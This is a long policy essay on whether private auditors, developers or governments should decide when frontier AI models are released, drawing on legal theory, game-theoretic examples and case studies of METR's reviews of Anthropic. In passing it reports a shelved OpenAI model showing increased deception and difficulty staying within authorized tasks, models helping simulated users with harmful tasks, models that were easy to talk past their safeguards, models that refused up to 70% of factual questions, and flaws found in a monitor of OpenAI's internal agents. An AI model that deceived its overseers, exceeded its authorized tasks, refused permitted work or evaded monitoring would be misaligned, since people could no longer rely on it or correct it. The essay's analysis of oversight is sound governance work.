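Some philosophers think that an institution can have authority without anyone's agreement if it is needed for something morally urgent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these theories functionalist. They are attractive where consent fails, because a person who refuses to cooperate out of selfishness or spite can't escape an authority that everyone needs. Applied to AI, the argument is that competing developers need a common judge to stop them from launching too early.

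Suppose two developers each have a nearly ready model, and each can launch now or wait three months for better safeguards. The table gives invented values for how good each outcome is for a developer, counting both its concern for safety and its sales.

| | Rival waits | Rival launches |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | 8 | 2 |
| Developer launches | 10 | 4 |

Whatever the rival does, the developer does better by launching. The rival is in the same position, so both launch and get 4 each, though each would have got 8 if both had waited.

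Two AI companies could promise each other not to launch until their safeguards are adequate. But if each company judged its own safeguards, one might sincerely decide after three weeks that it was ready. The other would see a broken promise and launch as well. They need someone whose ruling binds them both, and this person doesn't have to be wiser than either. Hershovitz gives the example of deciding which side of the road people should drive on. An institution that can enforce an answer may have authority on this question without any expertise.

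Driving is an easier case, because once everyone else keeps to the right, nobody wants to drive on the left. A developer whose rival is waiting still gets 10 by launching, compared with 8 by waiting. The common judge therefore needs a penalty to enforce its rulings. With these numbers, any penalty greater than 2 makes waiting the better choice whatever the rival does.

A penalty gives a developer a selfish reason to comply. Functionalists such as Christopher Wellman add a moral reason, the principle of fairness, which holds that people who benefit from others' restraint under a reasonably just scheme must do their fair share in return. A developer that spends two months without fear of being beaten to market, then launches while its rival is still waiting, takes advantage of the rival's restraint.

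Robert Nozick argued against the principle of fairness with the example of neighbors who take turns entertaining everyone over a loudspeaker. Enjoying the broadcasts doesn't oblige you to take a turn. Functionalists reply that entertainment is optional, whereas some goods are indispensable to a satisfactory life, and protection from a man-made pandemic is surely one of them. The argument may even fit AI companies better than it fits citizens. Wellman was puzzled that one citizen's disobedience makes almost no difference to whether the state can do its job. But when only a few developers are competing, one early launch could end everyone's restraint.

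Simmons also objects that Amnesty International does admirable work but can't demand dues from people who never joined, because they are free to do good in other ways. A developer could similarly say that it meets its duty by obeying a different auditor that is just as good. One reply is that an auditor accepted by only one of the rival developers isn't a common judge, but this works only after the rivals have settled on an auditor. Until then, the argument from necessity shows that somebody should have the job, but not who should have it.

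Being effective isn't enough to give an institution the right to bind developers. Simmons imagines a state that annexes part of its neighbor's territory and then governs it justly. Most people feel it still has no right to rule there. Functionalists can reply that real annexations nearly always involve injustice and violence, which may explain the feeling. But a peaceful example seems just as troubling. Suppose the largest cloud computing company announces that it will cut off any developer that defies an auditor of its choosing. Every developer obeys, and the AI race slows. The result may be excellent, but it is hard to believe that the company has acquired the right to decide which AI models the world may have.

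The argument from necessity is a better reason for a legislature to act, and for developers to accept the result, than for an auditor to appoint itself. It also depends on the facts. A developer with no close rival isn't in a race, and a judge with power only over American companies can't assure them that a foreign competitor will wait. A government agency could also serve as the common judge instead of a private auditor.

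### Private auditors and public power

Many people would say that an auditor with the power to bind developers has to be a government agency, because stopping companies from selling their products to protect the public is a public power. American constitutional law contains a version of this idea, the private nondelegation doctrine, which limits how far Congress can hand government power to private parties.

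The classic case is *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). A federal law let the larger coal producers, together with representatives of the miners, set hours and wages that bound the rest of the industry. The Supreme Court struck it down, partly because Congress had given this power to private people whose interests might conflict with those of the businesses they regulated. The Court wrote that an official body would at least be "presumptively disinterested." The objection resembles Coke's complaint about the college of physicians. It would apply fully if OpenAI could delay Anthropic's models. It applies less clearly to an auditor with no stake in either company, though such an auditor would still be a private body giving legally binding orders to other private bodies.

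Congress tried again, and in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) the Court upheld a different arrangement. According to Project DisCo, private entities could make recommendations as long as a government agency kept final authority.

The Court applied the same principle in June 2025 in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. Telephone companies have to pay into a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service, and a private company, the Universal Service Administrative Company, helps the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) work out how much they owe. According to SCOTUSblog, a federal appeals court had objected, among other things, that the FCC had outsourced the power to set fees to a private group. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that "no impermissible transfer of authority has occurred," as quoted in Notice & Comment's *What FCC v. Consumers'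 Research Means*. The private company collected data and submitted estimates, which the FCC could approve, change or reject.

A law that let a private auditor issue final orders to AI developers would therefore be open to a serious constitutional challenge. If the auditor instead reported its findings and an agency decided what to do, the law would look much more like the arrangement the Court upheld. Such a law would be easiest to defend if the auditor only measured failure rates, and harder if the auditor also judged whether the remaining risk was acceptable, because the Court stressed that the private company in the FCC case made no policy. The doctrine limits what Congress can delegate, so it doesn't stop a developer from agreeing by contract to obey an auditor.

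Supervision by an agency changes who has authority over the developer. If the agency really decides, the order to delay comes from the agency, and the auditor goes back to supplying evidence, as a doctor does, to someone who can act on it. Voters who dislike the decision can complain to politicians who have some control over the agency but none over the auditor. The agency can also listen to groups the auditor has no reason to consult, such as hospitals that want the new model.

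An agency can also supervise an auditor in name only. An agency with no biologists might approve every order an auditor proposed because it couldn't tell good orders from bad ones. The auditor would then be making the decisions, and the official whom the public could blame for them would not have considered the matter. To supervise an auditor, an agency needs enough expertise to check whether the auditor tested the right model and whether the data support the conclusion, though it doesn't need to repeat the tests.

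The auditor's power also depends heavily on what happens if the agency does nothing. Under the FCC's rules, the proposed payments took effect unless the agency acted within 14 days. If an auditor's proposed delay took effect in the same way, a busy agency would leave most decisions to the auditor. If the proposal instead lapsed after 14 days without agency action, the developer could wait and then launch. A compromise would be to let the auditor stop a release for 14 days and require the agency to decide within that time whether to extend the delay. This would give the auditor a real but very short veto, which in the biology case might last long enough for someone to test the patch.

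## The case against giving private auditors binding power

Some people would refuse a private auditor even a 14-day veto, but they disagree about who should make the final decision instead. Some would leave it to the developer, others would let investors, insurers and customers act on the auditor's report, and others think only a government should be able to stop a release.

### Leaving the decision with the developer

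In October 2026, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defended self-regulation in an analysis of the pledge that leading developers had made with the White House. Under the pledge, each company sets up internal controls to monitor its models and gives an internal team the power to carry them out. It hires an outside auditor to check the controls and the team, and a committee of independent board members reviews the auditor's reports.

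The auditor in this arrangement can't overrule the company. Cato thinks the government still has "enough teeth to punish bad actors", because the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks a public promise. Cato also argues that if a model caused harm, the audit would help a court tell "reckless or negligent action" from "a true accident".

A defender of Cato's position could add that developers know their own systems best, though Cato doesn't argue this itself. The position is strongest when it combines that knowledge with responsibility. A developer loses sales if it waits too long to launch and faces lawsuits if it launches too soon, while an auditor doesn't bear both costs.

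In the biology case, a developer that launched on schedule would have the auditor's report in its files. If someone then used the model to make a weapon, the victims' lawyers would ask for that report, which would show that the company knew its safeguard failed one time in five. A chief executive who thinks about this may well delay the launch even though nobody has ordered her to.

But courts usually act after the harm, and they can't make a company pay more than it has. If a pandemic did $20 trillion of damage and the developer were worth $1 trillion, the company would bear only 5% of the harm even if the victims took everything. In the worked example for Raz's test, a selfish developer did better by ignoring the auditor when it bore less than 7.2% of the harm. Lawsuits therefore deter moderate harms better than they deter the harms that worry people most.

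Courts may also be bad at setting standards. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) points out that the great majority of tort cases (lawsuits over wrongful harm) end in dismissal or settlement, so they leave few precedents. Juries have awarded very different sums for similar injuries, and only about half of the money reaches the victims. If lawsuits came first, the earliest real safety standards for AI would come from judges and juries "with no particular expertise on the topic."

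Promises have limits too. Cato itself asks what would happen if a new developer never signed the pledge, and who would decide whether a company's controls were "robust", as the pledge requires. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that even if Anthropic acted responsibly in holding back its Mythos model because of cybersecurity risks, a system that "depends on which CEO is in charge" is not a safety regime. Freedman (2026), who runs the nonprofit Fathom, likewise writes that the next time a model does something dangerous, "the public shouldn't have to hope the company involved decides to disclose it."

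The threat of lawsuits could make audits worse. If a damning report can be used against a developer in court, the developer has a reason to hire an auditor who won't write one. Cato counts it as an advantage that companies can choose any auditor and that auditors don't need a government license. That keeps the system flexible, but it also lets a company worried about lawsuits decide how thorough its audit will be.

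### Certifying and letting others act

Financial auditors have a lot of influence over companies without giving them orders. Scholl explains in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that the government sets rules for financial reporting, companies pay accounting firms to report on them, and investors, lenders and business partners use the reports to decide whether to deal with the company. An accountant who thinks a company has overstated its profits can't make it close a factory, but she can refuse to approve its accounts, and its bank may then refuse it a loan.

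The bank doesn't need any authority over the company, because it is only deciding what to do with its own money. AI audits could work the same way. If an auditor reported that a safeguard fails one time in five, a hospital could decline to buy the model, an insurer could decline to cover the developer, and a regulator could open an investigation. The auditor would only have to measure the failure rate, and each reader would decide for itself how much failure to accept.

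This is probably the most attractive alternative to binding audits, but it relies on readers who have something to lose. A bank that trusts false accounts may lose its money, but a software company that buys access to an AI model loses almost nothing if the model helps a stranger make a weapon. Scholl observes that people who buy buildings want strict fire codes because they don't want their buildings to burn down, whereas some buyers of AI might see minimal checks as a sign that the developer had concentrated on features. The people most at risk may not be customers, in which case they can't take their business elsewhere.

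A published opinion may also fail to prompt anyone to act in time. Investors can take weeks to study a set of accounts, but a model can reach millions of people on the day it launches. The Belfer Center's study gives another reason to doubt that published opinions prompt action, because it found no specific and proportionate public response to most of the serious findings it examined.

LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* suggests requiring developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers reading the audits would lose money if they relied on a careless one. This is a good idea for ordinary harms, but an insurer couldn't cover the full cost of a pandemic. And if a developer couldn't launch without insurance, an insurer could veto the launch by refusing coverage, which would give a private company the power this position was meant to deny it.

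### Regulatory markets and licensed verifiers

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes a more elaborate system. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which the system would regulate. They think governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, but they also object to leaving the rules to industry, because people disagree about questions such as what makes a hiring algorithm fair. When steamboat boilers were exploding in the nineteenth century, engineers could write the safety standards without a vote because everyone agreed that boilers shouldn't explode.

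Under their proposal, a government would choose an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It would then license several private regulators that could show their methods achieved it. Every company in the field would have to hire one, though it could switch to another. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, but any that failed to achieve the outcome could lose its license. For biological weapons, where there is no accident rate to measure, a group of experts would judge whether a testing company's methods justified "high confidence" that a model could resist the best available attacks.

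The private regulators that Hadfield and Clark propose could do far more than certify. Governments would authorize them to "collect fines or impose requirements", and a regulator of self-driving cars might even be able to modify the cars' algorithms. Their authority would come partly from a contract with the company and partly from the government. Hadfield and Clark therefore don't really oppose private binding power, although people often mention their proposal alongside similar but weaker ones.

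Fathom proposes one of these. Governments would again set the outcomes, and accredited private bodies called independent verification organizations (IVOs) would check whether AI products achieved them, but developers could choose whether to take part. A product that passed would earn its developer "a rebuttable presumption of compliance or evidentiary support in litigation." Under such a presumption, a court assumes the developer met the standard unless the person suing proves otherwise. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* adds that certified developers might find it easier to get insurance.

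Scholl points out that Fathom's proposal leaves out the power to penalize developers that Hadfield and Clark would give private regulators. A verifier can refuse to certify a developer's product, and may lose a client as a result, but it can't fine the developer. Under this proposal, the developer in the biology case could launch without a certificate.

Ball, then a fellow at Fathom, worked out a version in which losing the certificate would harm a developer more. Certified developers would be protected from all tort claims over other people's misuse of their models, unless they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The private body could withdraw this protection from a developer that broke its standards. Ball compares AI to the telephone network, since victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company. He also imagines a world where humans still have the minds of apes,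 and a woman discovers and sells spring water that gives them full human intelligence. He thinks it would be absurd to hold her liable for everything that anyone did with intelligence.

That seems right, but suing a developer over a specific weakness its auditor has just demonstrated is much narrower than blaming it for intelligence in general. Ball's exception for recklessness might cover such a case, though a court would have to decide.

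The threat to withdraw protection from lawsuits is also only as strong as the developer's fear of being sued. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the protection saves a developer $30 million a year and that delaying a launch by a month costs $50 million. The developer would do better to give up a year's protection than to wait a month. More valuable protection would make the threat stronger, but protection is most valuable where victims would otherwise have had the best claims.

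Protection from lawsuits also affects people who never dealt with the verifier. If an ordinary consultant wrongly approves a model, the people it harms can still sue the developer as before, but if a licensed verifier approves it, they will find it harder to get compensation. The verifier couldn't order the developer to wait, but by approving a model it would alter strangers' legal rights, which is a legal power in Hart's sense. A legislature could grant that power, but it would need at least as good a justification as for a power to delay a release, since a mistaken delay doesn't take away anyone's right to sue.

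Even supporters of verification doubt that it should be voluntary for the worst risks. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece in favor of verification, accepts voluntary checks for everyday problems but calls catastrophic risks "too consequential to leave optional". In 2026 Fathom welcomed the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers while leaving emergency orders to the government. Fathom wanted the government to be able to push companies to fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent." So it too wants developers that ignore a bad result to face pressure, but from the government.

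### What a market of auditors rewards

Scholl thinks competition would lower verifiers' standards. Suppose one licensed verifier takes six weeks and tries every attack it can think of, while another takes two weeks and does the least its license requires. Both certificates have the same legal effect, so a developer in a hurry will choose the faster verifier, and the slower one will have to speed up or lose its clients. Scholl expects verifiers to provide the minimum that the government demands "while optimizing for speed and cost for their clients", much as credit rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis.

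Hadfield and Clark answer that the government would watch the results and revoke the licenses of careless regulators. This could work well for self-driving cars, because accidents are common enough to count, but it would work badly for rare disasters. Suppose a careful verifier's approvals lead to one successful misuse every 500 years and a careless verifier's to one every 112 years, the two estimates from the biology case. The careless verifier would have about a 91% chance of getting through its first ten years without a misuse, compared with 98% for the careful one. A government that waited for results would have almost no way to tell them apart. It would have to examine their methods instead, as the group of experts would, and that requires much of the technical skill it was hoping to get from them.

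Only a few companies build the most capable models, so there might be as many private regulators as developers. That would weaken Hadfield and Clark's argument that a government could more easily supervise five or ten private regulators than a thousand companies. They also argue that the regulators would have an incentive to expose one another's cheating, but they concede that a competitive market is hard to sustain when there are only two or three companies to regulate.

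The government could assign verifiers at random so that developers couldn't shop for a lenient one. Scholl replies that this would destroy the competition that was supposed to make verifiers innovate. That loss is serious if the main aim is to invent better tests, but less so if it is to get honest results from existing ones.

Scholl's argument is mostly about auditors that approve too much, so it is strongest against schemes in which approval brings legal protection. A lenient auditor that had only a veto, and whose approval gave the developer nothing, would be nearly useless but would do little direct harm. It could still do some indirect harm if the public or the developer's own staff took the lack of a veto as a sign that the model was safe.

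### Leaving the decision with the government

Scholl criticizes the market but doesn't propose a government regulator to replace it. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, wants the government to decide. In the *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), he said that the administration's plan for voluntary reviews "lacks real teeth". He argued that responsible developers would cooperate but others might not, and that the process "shouldn't be optional", though it mustn't be bureaucratic.

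On November 17, 2026, Gottheimer called for mandatory government reviews before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, he said that outside testers can help developers but don't have the capacity or the security clearances to replace the government. Clearances matter because an auditor may need classified information about how people have built weapons to judge whether an answer would help someone build one. Without that information, the auditor could overestimate or underestimate the danger.

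A week earlier he had introduced the American AI Security Act with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to their most powerful models before release, along with information about training and safety tests. The agency would have 30 days, which it could extend by another 30, to look for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before launching, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Under a similar 2025 Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the Department of Energy would run the tests and, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers that broke the rules would face steep daily fines.

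The strongest case against giving private auditors binding power is that the public has the right to decide what dangers it will live with. If the public holds that power instead, nobody has to trust a company's choice of auditor, and a reckless developer can't opt out.

The government may not know enough to review AI models itself. Hatheway notes that private companies own nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that most of the researchers who could evaluate the leading models work for the companies that build them. Fathom's *IVOs in Action* says that governments lack the "nimbleness, speed, and expertise" to govern AI alone. Funding is also a problem. Ball gives the example of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls on AI chips. Congress hasn't given the bureau enough money to enforce the controls properly, even though they have had support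 from both parties. An underfunded reviewer would often miss its deadline under Gottheimer's bill, and models would be released without review.

This problem seems fixable. Ball acknowledges that, by most accounts, the British and American governments have hired able people for their AI safety institutes. A government could also pay private auditors to run the tests and give some of their staff security clearances, while still making the decision itself.

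It would be harder to stop a government from using its power for political ends. Ball expects teachers, doctors, lawyers and others whose work AI threatens to lobby any central regulator to slow AI down, for instance by requiring a licensed professional to check a model's work. Cato worries more about the president's officials. It points out that the government has already used export controls to effectively ban Anthropic's models from the market, and it considers broad, undefined powers over developers "ripe for abuse".

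Gottheimer's bill would limit these dangers by confining the review to a few severe threats and setting a deadline. An agency that checks only whether a model helps with weapons or cyberattacks has little excuse to protect lawyers from competition. But the deadline protects developers less than it appears to, because an agency could finish on time and still recommend changes that a disfavored company couldn't make. Developers would need a published standard and a quick appeal to a court.

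Private auditors would still have plenty to do if only the government could bind developers. They could find flaws early enough for the developer to fix them before the official review, and give the agency evidence that didn't come from the developer. They could also make politically motivated decisions easier to detect. If an agency blocked a model that several auditors had found sound, or cleared one whose safeguard they had all broken, their published reports would give journalists, courts and voters a reason to ask why.

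## How well developers have judged their own models

Raz's test compares an auditor's judgment with the developer's, so applying it requires knowing roughly how often developers misjudge their own models. The error rates in the worked example were invented, and comparable figures for real developers don't seem to exist. Somebody has checked a developer's conclusion in only a few cases. The most detailed cases involve Anthropic, which has let METR review some of its safety claims since 2025.

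### A sound conclusion from weak evidence

Anthropic publishes risk reports that estimate how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe. In February 2026 it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and all weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Its evidence included an internal survey about how staff used Opus 4.6.

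METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument and thought it didn't adequately support the conclusion. The survey had too few respondents and its answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do the research alone.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests of the model suggested so and nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field. So Anthropic probably reached the right conclusion with a poor argument. Raz's test is about how well the developer decides, so the right conclusion counts in Anthropic's favor. But carelessness such as miscounting a survey answer could matter a great deal once a model is close to being dangerous, even though it does little harm before then.

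### The August report

By August, the possibility METR had raised was an open question. Anthropic's safety framework sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of AI progress. At that pace, dangerous abilities might arrive before anyone had built safeguards against them. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic planned to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development closely by the time it reached this threshold.

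Anthropic published its next risk report on August 14, covering the period to July 15. In the public version, the company acknowledged that AI assistance had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

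METR staff agreed in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

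Anthropic's staff and METR had looked at much the same data and come to nearly the same number, so neither clearly judged the facts better. But outsiders who read "not yet by a factor of 2" could not have known that the company's own estimate was so close to two. The August report is therefore stronger evidence that a developer may not be fully candid in public than that it judges its own models badly.

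### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had meanwhile begun a larger investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

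The investigators saw test scores for unreleased models, measures of how efficiently Anthropic trains its models, staff surveys and some of the company's forecasts. They did not request or receive access to the unreleased models. Anthropic could decline individual requests for data, and midway through the investigation, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

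METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. The data on unreleased models were important because, as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and had otherwise continued at the old rate. The estimates below compare recent progress with Anthropic's earlier rate, except where noted.

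| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, August | Less than 2 |
| METR's calculation from one indicator in the private report | 1.97 |
| METR's main analysis of benchmark scores | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses of the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's analysis with all developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment, October | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

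The philosopher Toby Ord also arrived at about 1.4. He argued that Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, that such runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability, and that the underlying trend is less steep after allowing for that jump. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR had based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the benchmark scores were just the part Anthropic had let it publish.

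METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but was very unsure of this figure. It gave little weight to informal polls in which staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. A researcher who can set up ten experiments in an afternoon may still have to wait for the computers to run them, and all ten may fail.

Outside experts had underestimated the acceleration before METR saw Anthropic's data. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected it to be substantial, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. About six weeks before METR reported, Anthropic's own estimate was at least 1.5 times. If METR is right, Anthropic's estimate was closer to the truth than the outsiders' expectations. This supports the view that developers know their own systems best, though it may only show that access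 matters more than skill.

### What the redactions hid

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In the report, METR wrote that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

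Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show rivals how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

The argument is reasonable, but it is also convenient for a company with rivals. The public can't tell how much of the redacted material would have helped another developer. It must trust both METR's conclusion and Anthropic's claim that the evidence needed to be hidden. Anthropic can read the full report and check METR's reasoning line by line, so it is best placed to find out whether METR is the better judge on this question.

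### The number and the threshold

METR and Anthropic disagreed slightly about the facts and more about what the threshold required. Suppose, for illustration, that the best estimate of the acceleration in July was 1.97, and that the uncertainty around it followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. There would then be about a 46% chance that the true figure was above 2. Anthropic could truthfully say it didn't believe it had reached the threshold, even though METR was also right that Anthropic might well have.

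The remaining disagreement is about the burden of proof. If Anthropic has to act only once a doubling is more likely than not, a 46% chance isn't enough. But the threshold is supposed to give an early warning. If missing a real doubling is five times as bad as a false alarm, the company should act whenever the chance is above one in six, though better measurement would not show whether five is the right ratio.

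The meaning of "doubling" was also open to dispute. The policy's wording, as quoted in *AI hallucinating misleading information*, was "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress." This could mean that the total pace has doubled, whatever the cause, or that AI alone has doubled it. If the pace has exactly doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised it to 1.8 times the old rate. Anthropic would then have met the threshold on the first reading but not the second, so people who agreed on every measurement could still disagree about whether it had been met.

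METR researcher Ajeya Cotra read her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already met the threshold. Anthropic had written in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it amended the filing to say it had now met it. The company based this judgment on how fast it was progressing overall and on the models it expected to build, not on its observations of the models it already had. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that in a document dated one day earlier, the company had said its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

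The two statements are consistent, because the earlier one was about a single model and the filing was about where the company's research was heading. According to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, the policy applies when staff observe or expect a doubling. But if an expected doubling is enough, it is fair to ask why Anthropic didn't expect one in August, when its central estimate was just below two and its models were still improving.

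METR did not prove Anthropic wrong. Its acceleration figure of about two was for October, while Anthropic's August statement covered models it had by mid-July, and METR's estimate may be mistaken. At most, Anthropic recognized almost four months late that it had crossed the threshold. The delay matters because the threshold was meant to trigger stronger security, and because Anthropic controlled it. In the same *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic both updated the threshold and judged that it had not reached it. An auditor with authority to measure the acceleration could have determined the figure, but would have needed a clearer standard to decide whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

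### Problems that developers found themselves

In the August report, Anthropic also admitted to a gap in the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on conversations with the company's contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier and retroactively changed its rating for the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

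This is a clearer error than the disputed factor of two, because there is no doubt about whether a filter was running. Anthropic misjudged for eleven months how well it had protected its own system. It eventually found the gap and published it, which counts in favor of its honesty.

A developer's own tests can stop a release, as OpenAI's did with GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to launch the model in October 2026, but Reuters reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved it (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the Wall Street Journal, the problems included more deception and difficulty staying within authorized tasks.

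OpenAI gave up a planned launch while its rivals were still releasing models, and no auditor had the power to make it do so. This is evidence that commercial pressure doesn't always win. The wait for a replacement was fairly short, since a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November. OpenAI therefore gave up less than if it had abandoned the product altogether, but there is no reason to think it knew in September exactly how long the wait would be.

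The decision is weaker evidence of how accurately OpenAI judges its own models. OpenAI was right to stop GPT-6.1 Astra if the model was as unsafe as the tests suggested, but wrong if the tests exaggerated the problem and the model was safe. An outsider would have to test the shelved model to find out. Even if the decision was correct, it doesn't show how many models with similar faults OpenAI failed to stop.

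Anthropic also held back, but it delayed training a model rather than releasing one. Vedomosti's *Anthropic отложила обучение новой модели Claude до января 2027 года* (2026) reported on November 30 that the company had postponed training its next model until January 2027 and would move more than 100 employees to safety work. Withholding a finished model would not have addressed the danger that METR was studying. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that Anthropic used the models behind the acceleration of its development internally and had never released them.

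### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models. Both relaxed some of the safeguards around their models so the tests could run. Each company then published its results under the title *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025).

Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 generally behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. Anthropic was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which often cooperated when a simulated user asked for help with clearly harmful tasks, such as developing a biological weapon. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted, but were worse than o3 at resisting attempts to get around their safeguards. In tests of factual accuracy,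 the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models refused far less often but made more factual errors.

Rivals have a motive to find fault with each other, so Anthropic deserves credit for praising o3. The exercise also showed that a developer can learn something from tests it didn't design. But the models were already on the market, so the results came too late to affect the decision to release them. Neither company had publicly predicted how its models would do on the other's tests. If OpenAI had published a prediction of how often GPT-4.1 would help the simulated user, anyone could have compared it with the result.

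### Who chooses what outsiders see

All of these cases became public because a developer allowed it or a journalist found out, so they may not be representative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer makes 100 safety claims and 5 are false, so its true error rate is 5%. If outsiders investigate the 20 most suspicious claims and find 4 of the false ones, the developer will appear to be wrong 20% of the time. If the developer instead invites them to check 20 claims it is sure of, it may appear never to be wrong.

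METR's access has varied a lot. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read drafts with and without redactions, along with other material. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report. A reviewer who sees only the developer's argument can find gaps in its reasoning but can't find a filter that the argument leaves out. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the 2026 review, though it made no redactions.

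Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. An evaluator might therefore soften a criticism without anyone asking it to. Companies that refuse all access create a worse problem, because their mistakes don't appear in the record. Anthropic's errors may be prominent partly because it let people look for them.

METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, also spent three weeks looking for flaws in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. They found several. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected the systems it used, though METR had not verified this. The flaws can show that OpenAI misjudged the monitoring system only if OpenAI had first said how good it thought the system was.

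### Data that would give an error rate

To calculate an error rate, a developer would have to record its conclusion about every model, including those it held back, before any outsider tested the model. Each conclusion would need to be specific enough to test against evidence, such as "the safeguard fails less than 2% of the time" or "there is a 40% chance that AI has doubled our pace". An outsider would then choose at random which conclusions to check and publish the results even if they were unremarkable. Testing the models the developer held back would show how often it was too cautious.

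Even a good program of this kind would yield evidence slowly. If an outsider checked 30 claims chosen at random and found no errors, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than about one in ten of the developer's claims were false. That might be reassuring for claims about a chatbot's politeness, but not for claims about biological weapons.

Release decisions are even harder to compare because there are so few of them. A comparison based on 80 planted flaws is feasible, but if one model in ten is unsafe, a company that produced ten models a year would need 80 years to produce 80 unsafe models. The evidence will have to come from planted flaws and from smaller claims, such as how often a safeguard fails or how much traffic a monitor covers.

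## Whether outside auditors are independent and competent enough

Raz's comparison requires knowing both how often a developer misjudges its own models and how often outside auditors go wrong. AI auditors have too short a history to show the second, but other auditors have been checking factories, bonds and medical devices for decades, and researchers have measured how some of them behave.

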